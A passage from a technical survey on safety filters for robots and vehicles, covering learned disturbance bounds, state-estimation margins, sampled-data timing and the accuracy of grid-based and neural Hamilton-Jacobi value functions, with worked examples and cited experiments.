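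While the system runs, the filter has to infer from data which α to use and whether any level set has a correct bound, because the theorem doesn't determine either.

### Testing the bound during operation

The stronger of the two tests that Fisac and colleagues propose follows the theorem directly. It computes the probability, given all the data so far, that the bound is correct along at least one surface V = α, with α between zero and the current value of V. If this probability drops below a threshold chosen by the designer, the filter applies the safe control even though V is still positive. Under the Gaussian-process model, the computed probability is a lower bound on the probability that the system stays safe forever.

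That probability is hard to compute. A surface has infinitely many points, so the method uses a sample of them, and each point adds a dimension to a joint normal distribution. The cited numerical methods can handle about 25 dimensions, enough for five surfaces with five points each, for example. The filter can instead give all 25 points to one surface at a time and keep the highest probability it finds. This gives a lower bound on the probability it needs, but the computation can still be too slow for a small robot's onboard computer. With six state variables the surface has five dimensions, and a grid with just two points along each would need 32 points.

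The test that takes less computation covers only the current state. It computes the probability that d lies within its bound there, given all measurements so far, including those made since the bound was set. In the vehicle example, the bound at 3 m/s runs from 0.19 to 0.96, and this probability starts at 95%. If a new residual at that speed is 1.2, the estimate of d rises to 0.88 and the probability falls to 71%. The filter then brakes if the designer's threshold is 80%.

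This local test guarantees less, and its guarantee doesn't cover later states. If the probability is 71%, the safe control keeps V from falling at that moment with probability at least 71%. A second result shows that if d is strictly inside its bound now, it stays inside for at least m/((L₁ + L₂)C) seconds, where m is the distance from d to the edge of the bound. L₁ and L₂ limit how fast the disturbance and the bound change from state to state, and C limits how fast the state moves. If m = 0.3, L₁ = L₂ = 0.1 and C = 10, this time is 0.15 seconds.

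### Three kinds of flight

Fisac and colleagues first tested a cautious fixed bound of ±1.5 m/s². They released a quadrotor in mid-air with all the weights of its learning controller set to zero, and its task was to alternate between heights of 1.5 m and 0.1 m. The quadrotor fell, and at the edge of the safe set the filter commanded full thrust and stopped it just above the floor. It hovered there for a while, switching rapidly between the two controllers. This slowed the learning, because the algorithm learned nothing about its own commands while the filter was overriding them. The learned controller could climb after about 40 seconds and roughly followed its target after 60, and the vehicle never crashed.

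In the next experiment, the quadrotor updated its bound in flight. It started with the same bound of ±1.5 m/s², collected data for 10 seconds and took about 2 more to compute a new bound and a new safe set. Ten seconds of data was too little, and the new safe set was too permissive. The quadrotor soon measured disturbances near the edge of the new bound, so the local test triggered the safe control several times and kept the vehicle away from the ground. A further update, based on 20 seconds of data, produced a safe set between the first two in size. The quadrotor went back to following its target, and the local test didn't intervene again.

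The last experiment tested a disturbance that the designers had deliberately not modeled. A lighter quadrotor followed a slow wave-shaped path under a bound of ±2 m/s², which amply covered its normal model error. About 45 seconds in, the researchers switched on a floor fan that blew sideways and slightly upwards. The quadrotor used some of its thrust to hold its position against the wind, and this acted as an unmodeled vertical force that grew stronger closer to the ground. The quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly without the local test, but when the test was used, the filter detected the mismatch and kept the quadrotor out of the affected region for the rest of the flight.

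These are individual flights with a two-variable model, and the researchers give no failure rate. The fan was also a fairly easy test, since its effect grew gradually as the vehicle descended and the first measurements gave a warning. The local test can't help against a gust that suddenly exceeds the bound and leaves too little room to recover. The fan also broke the assumption that d is a fixed function of the state, because the disturbance at a given height changed when the researchers switched it on. For conditions that change slowly, they suggest adding time as an input to the Gaussian process, so that old measurements count for less.

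### Bounds that follow the conditions

A filter that can measure the wind can adjust its bound on disturbances to match. In *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026), a drone had to fly through a narrow passage with a fan blowing into it. A simulated flow sensor supplied wind readings, and the filter updated its value function using bounds that the researchers had fitted beforehand for different fan speeds. The drone got through in 9 of 10 attempts. With a filter that assumed still air, the wind consistently pushed it into the obstacle.

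Measuring the current wind isn't enough if the wind is stronger further on. *From Space to Time* (Tonkens, Yip and colleagues, 2025) simulated a drone that visits goals between tall buildings, where the wind strengthens towards the street. One filter assumed the maximum wind everywhere. Another switched between value functions according to the wind at the drone's current position, and each function assumed that this wind would never get stronger.

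Their own filter assumes that the wind will keep rising at the rate the drone has recently measured. If the wind is 1 unit, the maximum is 3 and the rate is 0.5 per second, the worst wind is 4 seconds away. The filter then makes sure that the drone can get back above the buildings within those 4 seconds, to a zone where it can withstand the maximum. The researchers ran each filter on 50 flights with randomised wind:

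| Filter | Flights with a safety violation | Average closest distance to a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum wind assumed everywhere | 0% | 1.95 |
| Current wind assumed to last | 96% | 1.09 |
| Wind assumed to keep rising, V computed on a grid | 2% | 0.78 |
| Wind assumed to keep rising, V from a neural network | 34% | 1.02 |

The drone with the worst-case bound often never left its starting zone. Tonkens and colleagues attributed most of the 34% to errors in the neural network. They also compared neural network versions of the two adaptive filters on real drones, over five flights each, simulating wind by altering the drone's position readings. The drone crashed four times when the filter assumed that the current wind would last, and not at all when it assumed rising wind. Their method still needs a known maximum disturbance and a known limit on how fast the disturbance changes from place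 to place, so it still depends partly on the designer's judgement.

Other researchers calibrate the bound from recent errors. In *Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation*, Liu, Zhang and Lin (2026) did this on a real seven-joint robot arm that had to stay on one side of a virtual wall. Their controller estimates the disturbance a thousand times a second, and the error of that estimate depends on how fast the disturbance changes. To bound the error, they take the value that 90% of the most recent rates of change stayed below. This is a form of conformal calibration, which sets a threshold from past examples so that new ones exceed it at no more than a chosen rate. The arm crossed the wall when the filter ignored disturbances and when it used the estimate without a bound on its error. With the calibrated bound, the arm stayed on the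 right side and could work closer to the wall than with fixed bounds.

The guarantee behind this is weaker than the experiment suggests. It assumes that the recent errors are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and this fails if the disturbance is growing. It also covers only one step at a time. At a thousand steps a second, a 10% error rate allows about a hundred violations of the bound every second. Liu and colleagues conclude that the arm stays in its safe set with 90% probability, but a 90% chance at each step doesn't imply a 90% chance over a whole run.

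*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) deals with both problems by starting from a large margin known to be safe and adopting a smaller one only when the evidence supports it. Each candidate margin starts with an evidence score of 1. In the paper's example, the score rises by 5% each time the model error stays within the margin and falls by 45% each time it doesn't. The filter certifies the margin when the score reaches 20, which takes at least 62 steps. If the error has at least a 10% chance of exceeding the margin at every step, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the filter checks. This holds even though the filter's own actions influence the errors.

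The paper's simulations ran each method 200 times on a robot in a maze, with a limit of 30% on the chance that the error exceeds the margin at any given step. Two methods that control only the average error rate over time broke this limit at least once in 99.5% and 65.5% of runs, while the certified margins never did. Still, 30% per step is a loose limit. With one of the paper's settings, the resulting bound on the chance of leaving the safe set reaches 100% five steps after the filter can first drop its large margin. The robot leaves the safe set less often than this bound allows, because an error larger than the margin often does no harm. The method also requires that the large margin be safe and that there be a known limit on how fast the risk can grow.

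*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) uses similar statistics in the opposite direction. Its monitor treats a certificate as valid until the evidence against it grows large enough, then stops the system. The chance of a false alarm during a run stays below a level the designer picks, but this doesn't limit how long a certificate that has stopped being valid can go undetected.

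## Knowing the state and acting in time

A real filter has only an estimate of the state and checks it at intervals. The proof for the vehicle and the wall doesn't account for estimation error or the time between checks, but extra distance from the wall can make up for both if the designer knows how wrong the estimate can be and how long the filter goes between checks.

### A margin for estimation error

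Suppose the gap reading can be off by 0.05 m and the speed reading by 0.1 m/s. At a speed reading of 3 m/s, the vehicle may be moving at 3.1 m/s, and stopping from that speed against the worst disturbance takes 3.1²/6 = 1.60 m. The vehicle may also be 0.05 m closer to the wall than the gap reading shows. The filter therefore has to brake at a gap reading of 1.65 m instead of 1.5 m. If it waits for 1.5 m, the vehicle can hit the wall at 0.95 m/s.

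The same reasoning works for any V with a Lipschitz constant L. If the estimate is never further than e from the true state, the true V is never more than L × e below the V that the filter computes. A filter that steps in when the computed V falls to L × e will act before the true V goes below zero. For the vehicle, V changes by 1 per metre of gap and by v/3 per m/s of speed, so errors of 0.05 m and 0.1 m/s require a margin of 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15 m at 3 m/s. (The slope rises a little between 3 and 3.1 m/s, which adds about 2 mm.) Using one L for every speed requires a larger margin. At a top speed of 20 m/s the slope is 6.7, so the same errors require a margin of 0.72 m, which would then apply even at walking pace.

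Estimation errors are dangerous only when they make the system seem safer than it is. A vehicle that underestimates its gap or overestimates its speed just brakes early. The filter in *Functional Observers for Output-Feedback Safety with High-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) therefore needs a limit only on how far the estimate can overstate safety, and it tightens its safety condition by that amount.

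A margin on V determines when the filter intervenes, but not which control it should apply. This doesn't matter for the vehicle, because full braking is right in every state it might be in. But a robot heading straight for a post should swerve left if it is slightly left of the post's centre and right if it is slightly right. When its position is too uncertain to tell which side it is on, the margin doesn't determine which way it should swerve.

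*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) compares ways of handling errors in the state estimate. The filters in the comparison use control barrier functions, which play the role of V but which a designer usually picks by hand. Point-based filters choose a control for the estimated state and tighten the safety condition by a margin. An early example is the measurement-robust barrier function of *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020). Set-based filters look for one control that is safe in every state the robot might be in.

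In simulations of a twelve-variable quadrotor model, with 1,000 flights per setting, a standard filter that treated the state estimate as exact was unsafe in 17.7% of flights at the higher of two error levels. A point-based filter from Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty*, adjusts its margin to the size of the error and was unsafe in 15.7%. This is consistent with its theorem, which beyond a certain error guarantees only that the quadrotor stays within an enlarged version of the safe set. A set-based filter had no unsafe flights but took 45 ms to compute each step, compared with half a millisecond for the standard filter. In a simpler simulation, set-based filters often had difficulty selecting a way round the obstacle.

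Rober and colleagues propose a compromise that takes the worst case over all possible states for the part of the motion that the control doesn't affect, and uses the estimated state for the part that it does. It had no unsafe flights and took 2.3 ms per step. It doesn't cover the difference between the control's effect at the true state and its effect at the estimate. Once the filter has a command, it can check whether that difference could matter, and the guarantee holds only when the check passes.

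### Where the error bound comes from

In a laboratory, the state often comes from motion capture, in which cameras around the room track the robot. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) used motion capture for a four-legged robot crossing a slanted ramp covered in slippery plates. Motion capture keeps errors in the state small, but it works only inside the room.

A robot usually relies on an observer to estimate its state. This is a program that runs the dynamics model alongside the machine and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. The filter in *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) needs an observer with a known, time-varying upper bound on its estimation error, given a limit on the initial error. Mathematicians have derived such bounds for several common observers.

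However, these derivations depend on the dynamics model. Suppose the vehicle measures its speed without error ten times a second and assumes that only its own braking changes the speed between readings. A disturbance of 1 m/s² makes the predicted speed wrong by 0.1 m/s just before the next reading, which would justify the error bound used above. If the disturbance is really 1.5 m/s², the error reaches 0.15 m/s. Because the disturbance bound is wrong, the vehicle needs more room to stop than V allows, and the margin no longer covers the error in its speed. Measuring every state variable directly would remove the error bound's dependence on the model, but the designer would then need evidence about the sensors.

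van Wijk and colleagues assume that measurement noise has a known limit, and they leave disturbances out of the dynamics to concentrate on the estimate. Their earlier work did the reverse, handling disturbances while assuming a perfectly known state.

Some errors also grow, because a robot that estimates its position by adding up its own movements drifts until an outside measurement corrects it. Rober and colleagues tested a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot whose odometry underestimated the distance travelled by up to 18%. A vehicle with that fault that started 20 m from the wall could hit it while its odometry still showed a gap of 3.6 m, so a 0.15 m margin would not help. The researchers also shifted the robot's sideways position estimate by 15 cm, then sent it past two obstacles ten times with each filter. The standard filter kept it safe in seven runs, and a version of their compromise that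 uses a neural network to set the margin kept it safe in all ten.

The researchers set the error bound to cover both the drift and the shift they had added, so the test shows how a filter performs with a good bound, but not how to get one. The learned version has no formal guarantee. A filter with a 10% chance of failing on each run would still complete ten runs without a collision about 35% of the time.

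*Estimation-Aware Reachability* handles changing errors by making the uncertainty part of the state. Its value function depends on the estimate and its covariance, which describes how large the errors are likely to be. The failure set grows by κ standard deviations of the position error, where the designer chooses κ. The method treats the difference between each new measurement and the observer's prediction as an extra disturbance, limited to κ standard deviations.

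The test was a simulated quadrotor that had to fly past a round obstacle in the worst possible wind, knowing everything but its position exactly. Each filter flew 2,000 times, and these are the results with κ = 3:

| Filter | Flights with a collision | Average closest distance to the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate treated as exact | 70.8% | −0.08 m (inside it) |
| Fixed margin for typical uncertainty | 0.2% | 0.43 m |
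| Fixed margin for the largest uncertainty | 0% | 0.79 m |
| Uncertainty included in the state | 0% | 0.49 m |

A well-chosen fixed margin did almost as well here. Filters with fixed margins did worse in a simulated chase, allowing collisions in 4.1% to 10.7% of runs, compared with 0.1% to 2.5% for the new filter. The reported reason is that noisy measurements kept moving the estimate towards danger even while the evader made the best possible moves, which gradually used up the margin. However, the new filter intervened in more than 90% of the chases.

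With κ = 3, the guarantee is that the true position is outside the failure set with at least 98.9% probability at each instant, not over a whole flight. The guarantee also requires a correct covariance, which an observer computes from its own models of the motion and the noise.

### Filters that run on cameras and lidar

A neural network can estimate position from a camera image, but researchers know the network's error only on images for which they also know the true position.

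*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) presents a reachability filter for this case. In the simulation, an aircraft taxis at 5 m/s while a neural network estimates its position on the runway from 8-by-16-pixel images, and an attacker alters each pixel slightly to mislead the network. At every step, a verification tool bounds the estimates the network could produce from any image within the attacker's limits. The filter widens that range by the network's ordinary error, then picks the steering that gives the highest V in the worst state within the range. The attack could steer the aircraft off the runway without the filter, but with it the aircraft stayed on, as did all 100,000 sampled trajectories consistent with its observations.

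The proof assumes that one steering direction is safe for every state in the range and that the network's ordinary error bound holds. The verification tool can't supply that bound, because it only limits how far the estimate moves when the pixels change a little and can't establish that the original estimate was right. The bound has to come from calibration after training, but a wet runway or a low sun can produce images unlike any in the calibration set. The 2020 work on measurement-robust barrier functions linked the worst-case error to how densely the training data cover the space. In a new place there may be no data nearby, so such a bound would be too loose to use.

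Lidar measures distances directly, but turning a scan into a safe set raises the same problem. In *One Filter to Deploy Them All*, Lin, Peng and Bansal (2024) trained a network on 1,000 random layouts with up to ten round obstacles each. It predicts V for a four-legged robot from the robot's state, a disturbance bound, and the distances to the nearest surfaces in 100 directions. To allow for the network's errors, they used conformal calibration on ten million samples from similar layouts. The network overstated V by more than 0.22 m in at most 10% of cases, by more than 0.49 m in at most 1%, and by more than 0.99 m in at most 0.1%. They set the filter to step in when the predicted V falls to 0.49 m.

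These error rates are for simulated layouts, and Lin and colleagues say the guarantee doesn't carry over directly to the real world, where the scans may differ from those in the calibration data. They ran into this problem in narrow corridors. The training layouts had no walls, and to get good performance they had to discard every reading outside a 90-degree cone in front of the robot and drop the 0.49 m margin.

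The filter still prevented most collisions on the real robot. The researchers tested five nominal controllers, running each ten times per floor condition. On a normal floor, the filter cut collisions from 31 in 50 runs to 1. With an oily patch before the first obstacle, it cut them from 48 to 9. The researchers attribute the remaining collisions to disturbances beyond the estimated bound, the delay before that estimate catches up, and errors in the network.

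If the sensors miss an obstacle, the filter computes V for a world without it, even when the position estimate is perfect. With 100 lidar beams, a post 0.2 m wide can stand undetected between two of them at any distance beyond about 3.2 m. Lin and colleagues also trained the network only on states that no obstacle hid from the lidar, so nothing supports its predictions for the space behind an obstacle.

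A cautious filter can treat all unseen space as solid. If the vehicle can see 10 m ahead, its speed must stay below √(6 × 10), or 7.7 m/s. A vehicle that treats unseen space as empty might be travelling at 12 m/s when a wall appears at 10 m, and would hit it at up to 9.2 m/s under full braking. The cautious rule doesn't help with a glass door, because a lidar beam can pass through the glass and the sensor then records open space.

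### Acting between checks

Now suppose that the readings are perfect but the filter checks them only every 0.05 s, and that the throttle can add as much as the brakes take away, 4 m/s². At one check the vehicle is doing 3 m/s with a gap just over 1.5 m. V is positive, so the filter lets the nominal controller accelerate towards the wall. With the worst disturbance, the vehicle gains 0.25 m/s before the next check and covers

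3 × 0.05 + ½ × 5 × 0.05² = 0.156 m.

It is then 1.34 m from the wall at 3.25 m/s and needs 3.25²/6 = 1.76 m to stop. Even under full braking it can hit the wall at nearly 1.6 m/s. To prevent this, the filter has to take over at 0.156 + 1.76 = 1.92 m from the wall.

*Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) treats an old reading as a state error, the difference between the state at the last check and the current state. In the example this error is at most 0.156 m and 0.25 m/s, and the calculation for estimation error gives the same 1.92 m. A filter can wait longer if it accounts for the nominal controller's proposed action. If that action is to coast, with neither throttle nor brakes, 1.70 m is enough.

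Borquez gives a general way to find the earlier threshold. It expands the unsafe set to include every state from which the system could enter that set within one interval under the worst-case control and disturbance. An ordinary reachability solver can compute the expanded set by starting from the finished V, running for one interval, and minimising over controls instead of maximising. For the vehicle, this gives the 1.92 m threshold.

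Borquez compared the ordinary unsafe set with an expanded one on a simulated robot moving at 0.3 m/s among four obstacles, with perfect state estimates and an exact model. The nominal controller ignored the obstacles. With the ordinary set, 11 of 100 runs were safe when the filter acted every 0.1 s, and 5 or 6 at intervals of 0.2 to 0.4 s. With the expanded set, 67 runs were safe at 0.1 s and 82 to 86 at the longer intervals.

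The expanded set makes the filter start in time, but V is still computed as if the safe control could change continuously afterwards. Borquez attributes the remaining failures to this. At 0.1 s, the robot typically went only 7.5 mm into an obstacle, less than the 2 cm spacing of the grid for V, so some failures may come from the grid instead.

Sampled-data reachability removes the assumption by changing the game so that the control picks a value at each check and holds it until the next check, while the disturbance can change at any time. For the vehicle, the safe set stays the same because full braking is the best choice throughout the stop. For a robot that steers, the set can shrink because a turn that is right for 0.1 s may be wrong if held for 0.4 s. Mitchell, Chen and Oishi published a method of this kind in 2012, but Borquez says existing software rarely supports it.

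*Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) likewise redefines the safe set for a backup controller that updates at intervals. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) proves that a condition checked only at the updates also keeps the system safe between them if it includes a suitable margin. Without such a margin, these checks can miss a collision. At 3 m/s the vehicle moves 15 cm between checks, so in a simulation it can pass through a thin barrier undetected.

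The smoother rule that limits how fast V can fall starts braking early, but it can still fail when it is applied in discrete steps. At 3 m/s, with γ = 1 per second, V can lose only about 5% of its value between checks, so it stays above zero. But if the vehicle moves at 1 mm/s with a gap of 5 mm, the rule allows full throttle, and the vehicle can touch the wall before the next check. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023) warns that such failures are easy to construct.

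Waiting until the last moment to intervene also worsens the effects of other errors. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) simulated a four-legged robot under pushes of up to 50 newtons from an adversary trained to make it fail. The robot stayed safe in 16% of runs without a filter and in 38% with a least-restrictive filter. The paper attributes the filter's failures to errors in the learned value function, which the late intervention amplified.

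Computation time adds to the interval between checks. The taxiing filter took 0.032 s per step, during which the aircraft moved 16 cm. If the vehicle's filter needs 0.02 s to turn a reading into a command, the nominal controller can remain in control for 0.07 s after a reading that looked safe, and the threshold at 3 m/s rises from 1.92 m to 2.09 m.

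## The accuracy of the computed safe set

The guarantee also requires the filter to use the correct V. For most machines a computer has to approximate V, and the approximation can be too high. If the vehicle's computed V is 5 cm too high at 3 m/s, the filter brakes at a gap of 1.45 m instead of 1.5 m, and the vehicle can hit the wall at 0.55 m/s.

"Correct" here means correct for the model. The methods below limit how far the computed V can differ from the V that follows from the dynamics model and the disturbance bound. They do not test whether the real system matches the model.

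### Solving on a grid

A grid solver stores V at regularly spaced states. For the vehicle, a grid covering gaps up to 20 m and speeds up to 10 m/s, with a point every 0.1 m and every 0.1 m/s, would have about 20,000 points. V starts out equal to the margin l at each point, which here is the gap. The solver then works backwards in time. At each point it estimates the gradient of V from the neighbouring points, finds the best control and the worst disturbance for that gradient, and updates V by its estimated change over one short time step. It keeps the old value if the new one is higher, because looking further ahead can't improve the worst margin. At a gap of 2 m and a speed of 3 m/s, V starts at 2, drops to 1.985 after a step of 0.005 s, and settles at about 0.5 after 200 steps.

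The computation and memory required grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Each additional variable with 100 grid points makes the grid 100 times larger, so a third variable brings the vehicle's grid to two million points and a fourth to 200 million. For their five-variable race car, Wang and colleagues used 122, 82, 72, 13 and 17 points, about 159 million in all. Doubling the resolution would take 32 times as many points. It would also halve the time step, because a solver becomes unstable if the state can cross much more than one cell per step, so the computation would grow 64-fold. A quadrotor model with 13 variables is infeasible, because even a very coarse grid with ten points per variable would have ten trillion points and take up 40 terabytes at four bytes per point.

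Better hardware and code have made small problems very fast to solve. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, solve a three-variable chase between two aircraft in 9 milliseconds on one workstation graphics card, with 51 points per variable. A filter could therefore recompute V many times a second as its disturbance bound changes. A four-variable chase takes 16 milliseconds with 31 points per variable and 222 milliseconds with 51. Computation still grows exponentially with the number of variables, and Weekly and Bayen recommend other methods above four. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, put the limit for grid solvers at six variables.

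### How accurate a grid is

Interpolating on a grid can overestimate V near a kink. A robot driving at a post can swerve left or right, so V is the larger of the values for the two swerves, and it has a valley where they are equal. Suppose V is −0.05 m at the bottom and rises by 1 m for every metre to either side. Grid points 0.1 m to the left and right of the bottom both have a V of 0.05 m. A filter that interpolates between them also gets 0.05 m at the bottom, and so treats an unsafe state as safe. For the vehicle and the wall, V bends the other way, so interpolation makes it too low, by less than half a millimetre on the grid above.

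In practice the errors are often small. *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (2015) compares a grid solution with the known exact answer to a four-variable problem. The largest error was about one grid spacing, the average was roughly a tenth of that, and both shrank as the grid became finer.

The error measured on one problem doesn't bound the error on another, though. Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025), in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, point out that grid solvers generally don't account for discretisation error, so the computed unsafe set may be too large or too small. Theorems show that the error vanishes as the grid spacing goes to zero, and for one class of schemes it shrinks at least as fast as the square root of the time step. Halving this error bound can require a grid four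 times finer in every direction, or 1,024 times as many points for a problem with five variables. The more accurate formulas that modern solvers use fall outside this class.

Two good solvers can also disagree. Weekly and Bayen compared their program with a standard library on the same problems. For the three-variable chase, the unsafe sets differed by four cells out of about 11,200. For the four-variable chase, their unsafe set was 7.1% to 7.5% smaller than the library's. They traced the gap to differences in how the programs extend V beyond the edge of the grid and how much artificial smoothing they add. With both choices aligned, the sets agreed to within 0.3% on the finest grid. An engineer with only one of the programs would have had no reason to suspect a difference. The coarser rounding of 32-bit arithmetic also changed the classification of up to 0.1% of the unsafe cells on the four-variable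 problems, compared with 64-bit arithmetic, and Weekly and Bayen advise treating a thin band along the boundary as uncertain.

A grid can yield a proof if the solver computes a bound that holds throughout each cell. Tabbara and colleagues do this for systems that move in discrete time steps. They simulate one step from the centre of a cell, then widen the result by the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics times half the cell's width, so that it covers everywhere the system could go from that cell. They assign the cell a value by assuming that the system lands in the worst cell the widened region touches, which gives a lower bound on the true V. They split the cells they can't yet classify and repeat. The result is a proven safe set at any resolution. However, their model has no disturbance, the proof covers only the end of each time step, and their largest example has five state variables.

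### Replacing the grid with a neural network

DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin introduced in 2021, represents V with a neural network instead of a table. The network takes a state and the remaining time τ and returns a value. The computation needed then depends on how complicated V is, not directly on the number of state variables. Later versions compute V as l(x) + τ·N(x, τ), where N is the network's output, so V automatically equals the margin l when no time remains.

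Training requires no examples of the true V. At random states and times, the training program computes the residual

r = ∂V/∂τ − max min ∇V · f.

The max and min are over controls and disturbances, as before. The second term in the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs inequality is −r, because τ counts down while time runs forward. It is also the rate at which the learned V changes as the system moves under the best control and the worst disturbance, so a positive r means V falls when it shouldn't. DeepReach minimises the average size of min{l − V, −r}, which is zero everywhere for the correct V. Training starts with τ near zero and gradually extends to the full period. The experiments in *ConDR* use networks with three layers of 512 neurons and about 65,000 random points per training step.

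A network can have a small average loss and still classify some unsafe states as safe. One reason is that the average can hide large local errors, since a mean residual of 0.001 m/s is compatible with a residual of 0.1 m/s on 1% of the states. Another is that the loss penalizes positive and negative residuals equally, so V is as likely to be too high as too low. *ConDR* reports that DeepReach's V was above the true V at 53% of the states tested in a six-variable version of the two-aircraft chase.

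Jang and Xiao give another reason the computed safe set can be wrong, which applies even when the residual is zero almost everywhere. The equation constrains V only where V has a gradient, and the kinks where it has none take up no volume, so random sampling practically never lands on one. They prove that without a disturbance, a function that starts from the right margin and satisfies the equation everywhere except at kinks is never below the true V, so any error is on the unsafe side.

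### Testing random states

Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, test the trained network by simulation. They draw N random states from those where the learned V exceeds some level, simulate each with the network's own safety controller, and count the failures k. A state counts as a failure if this controller lets the system crash, even if a better one would have prevented it, so the test covers the controller as well as the value.

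To turn k into a guarantee, they find an ε for which

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β.

The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if a fraction ε of the set were unsafe. If this probability is at most β, the unsafe fraction is at most ε with confidence 1 − β. When no run fails, the condition reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β. With β = 10⁻¹⁶, about 3.7 million runs without a failure show that at least 99.999% of the set is safe.

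Lin and Bansal's main example is a nine-variable model of three cars that must not collide. The largest set with no failures in simulation covered 56% of the state space. Accepting some failures raised the coverage to 81% and lowered the guarantee to 99.974%. Lin and Bansal also prove that conformal calibration gives the same bound, and researchers use this calibration for filters that run inside learned world models.

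The test can detect a bad network. For a six-variable rocket that had to land without entering no-go zones, no part of DeepReach's safe set reached the 99.99% safety level. After Lin and Bansal retrained the network on the outcomes of simulated flights, 19% of the state space reached that level.

A guarantee about a fraction of the states is weaker than the filter's original guarantee, which holds for any nominal controller. Suppose that a filter covers gaps up to 20 m and speeds up to 3 m/s, and that it brakes 15 cm too late at speeds between 2.9 and 3 m/s but is correct otherwise. Only 0.026% of the states it accepts are unsafe, so it meets the 99.974% standard. But a controller that always approaches the wall at 2.95 m/s brings the vehicle to one of those states every time, and under the worst disturbance the vehicle hits the wall at 0.95 m/s. The filter acts only on the boundary of the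 safe set, which has no volume, so a limit on the unsafe volume doesn't ensure that the filter brakes in time.

The simulations also leave out disturbances, and Lin and Bansal list handling them as future work. Simulating one disturbance shows only that the system stays safe under that disturbance, and finding the worst one is as hard as computing V. *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Muenprasitivej and Aksaray, 2026) simulates the undisturbed path and assumes a known limit on how far any disturbance can push the robot off it. The designer has to justify that limit.

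### Checking the residual everywhere

Random tests can miss a small region where the error is large, but a solver can rule out such regions. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) uses an SMT solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of formulas or proves that there are none. The method writes the network and its derivatives as formulas and uses the solver to search for a state and time where the error exceeds a limit. If the solver finds one, the method retrains the network with extra samples near it and runs the solver again. If the solver proves that there is none, the limit holds at every state and time in the region.

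There are two limits. At the final time T, the learned V may differ from the margin function by at most e1. Everywhere else, the equation may be off by at most e2. They prove that the learned V at time t is then within

e1 + e2(T − t)

of the true V. The error in the equation is an error in the rate of change of V, so it adds up over the time that remains. The bound works in both directions, and therefore also limits how much of the true safe set the filter gives up.

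The worked example uses about the smallest system that moves like a vehicle, with a position, a speed and a control that sets the acceleration. There is no disturbance, and the time horizon is one second. The network has a single hidden layer of 16 neurons. With e1 = 0.015 and e2 = 0.285, for a total of 0.30, the proof took 23 minutes. At a total of 0.27, the solver found a counterexample within 22 seconds, and after retraining it proved the bound in 46 minutes. A proof at 0.243 took another 92 minutes. At 0.219, the solver again found a counterexample, which further training couldn't remove.

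An error of 0.243 is large here, because the function at the start runs from −0.5 at the centre of the region to zero at its edge. If the same error in metres applied to the vehicle and the wall, the filter would have to brake at 1.74 m instead of 1.5 m. Solanki and colleagues say that the solver limits the size of the network in practice, and their 16 neurons are far fewer than the 1,536 in the DeepReach networks above. Their proof for this system does cover every state in the region, which sampling cannot do.

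### The shift rule

Only overestimates of V threaten safety, because a V that is too low just makes the filter intervene early. *ConDR* proves a one-sided version of the bound. If the learned V never exceeds l and its residual r is at most δ everywhere, then V is too high by at most δT over T seconds. A filter that intervenes when V falls to δT instead of zero is then safe in the model.

Under the network's own best control, V falls by at most δ per second whatever the disturbance does, so after s seconds V is at least its starting value minus δs. The margin l is never below V, so it has the same lower bound at that time.

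Suppose a network has learned p − v²/6.1 for the vehicle instead of p − v²/6. At 3 m/s the residual is v − 3v/3.05 = 0.049 m/s, and it shrinks as the vehicle slows. The vehicle needs one second to stop, so the rule with δ = 0.05 m/s gives an error of at most 0.05 m, and the filter should brake when the computed V reaches 0.05 m. The actual error is 0.025 m. The rule overestimates it by assuming a residual of 0.05 m/s for the whole second.

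A longer period makes the shift larger, but a short period can be worse. At 6 m/s the vehicle needs two seconds to stop. A V computed for only one second ahead reaches zero at a gap of 4.5 m, the distance the vehicle covers in that second while braking. If the filter waits until then to brake, the vehicle hits the wall one second later at 3 m/s. The period has to be long enough for V to settle, and the shift has to cover the whole period.

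### Training towards the safe side

The shift rule requires a network with a small positive residual everywhere, and DeepReach doesn't aim for one. *ConDR* changes the training in three ways:

- It computes V as l minus τ times a quantity that is always positive, so V can't exceed l.
- It penalises r only where r is above −ε, where ε is a small safety margin. The network can then miss its target by up to ε before V starts falling when it shouldn't.
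- It adds penalties that keep V from sinking further than necessary, because a network that classifies every state as unsafe would otherwise satisfy the rest.

The last change was essential. Without the extra penalties, and with ε at zero, the network classified every state in the two-aircraft chase as unsafe. The filter therefore always intervened, but the gradient of such a V gives little information about which way to turn. The aircraft collided in 34.8% of runs, compared with 17.8% without a filter.

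The paper proves that the exact solution of the altered problem never exceeds the true V and is at most ετ below it, which is 0.02 for ε = 0.02 and a horizon of one second. The trained network only approximates that solution, so the theorem doesn't apply to the network.

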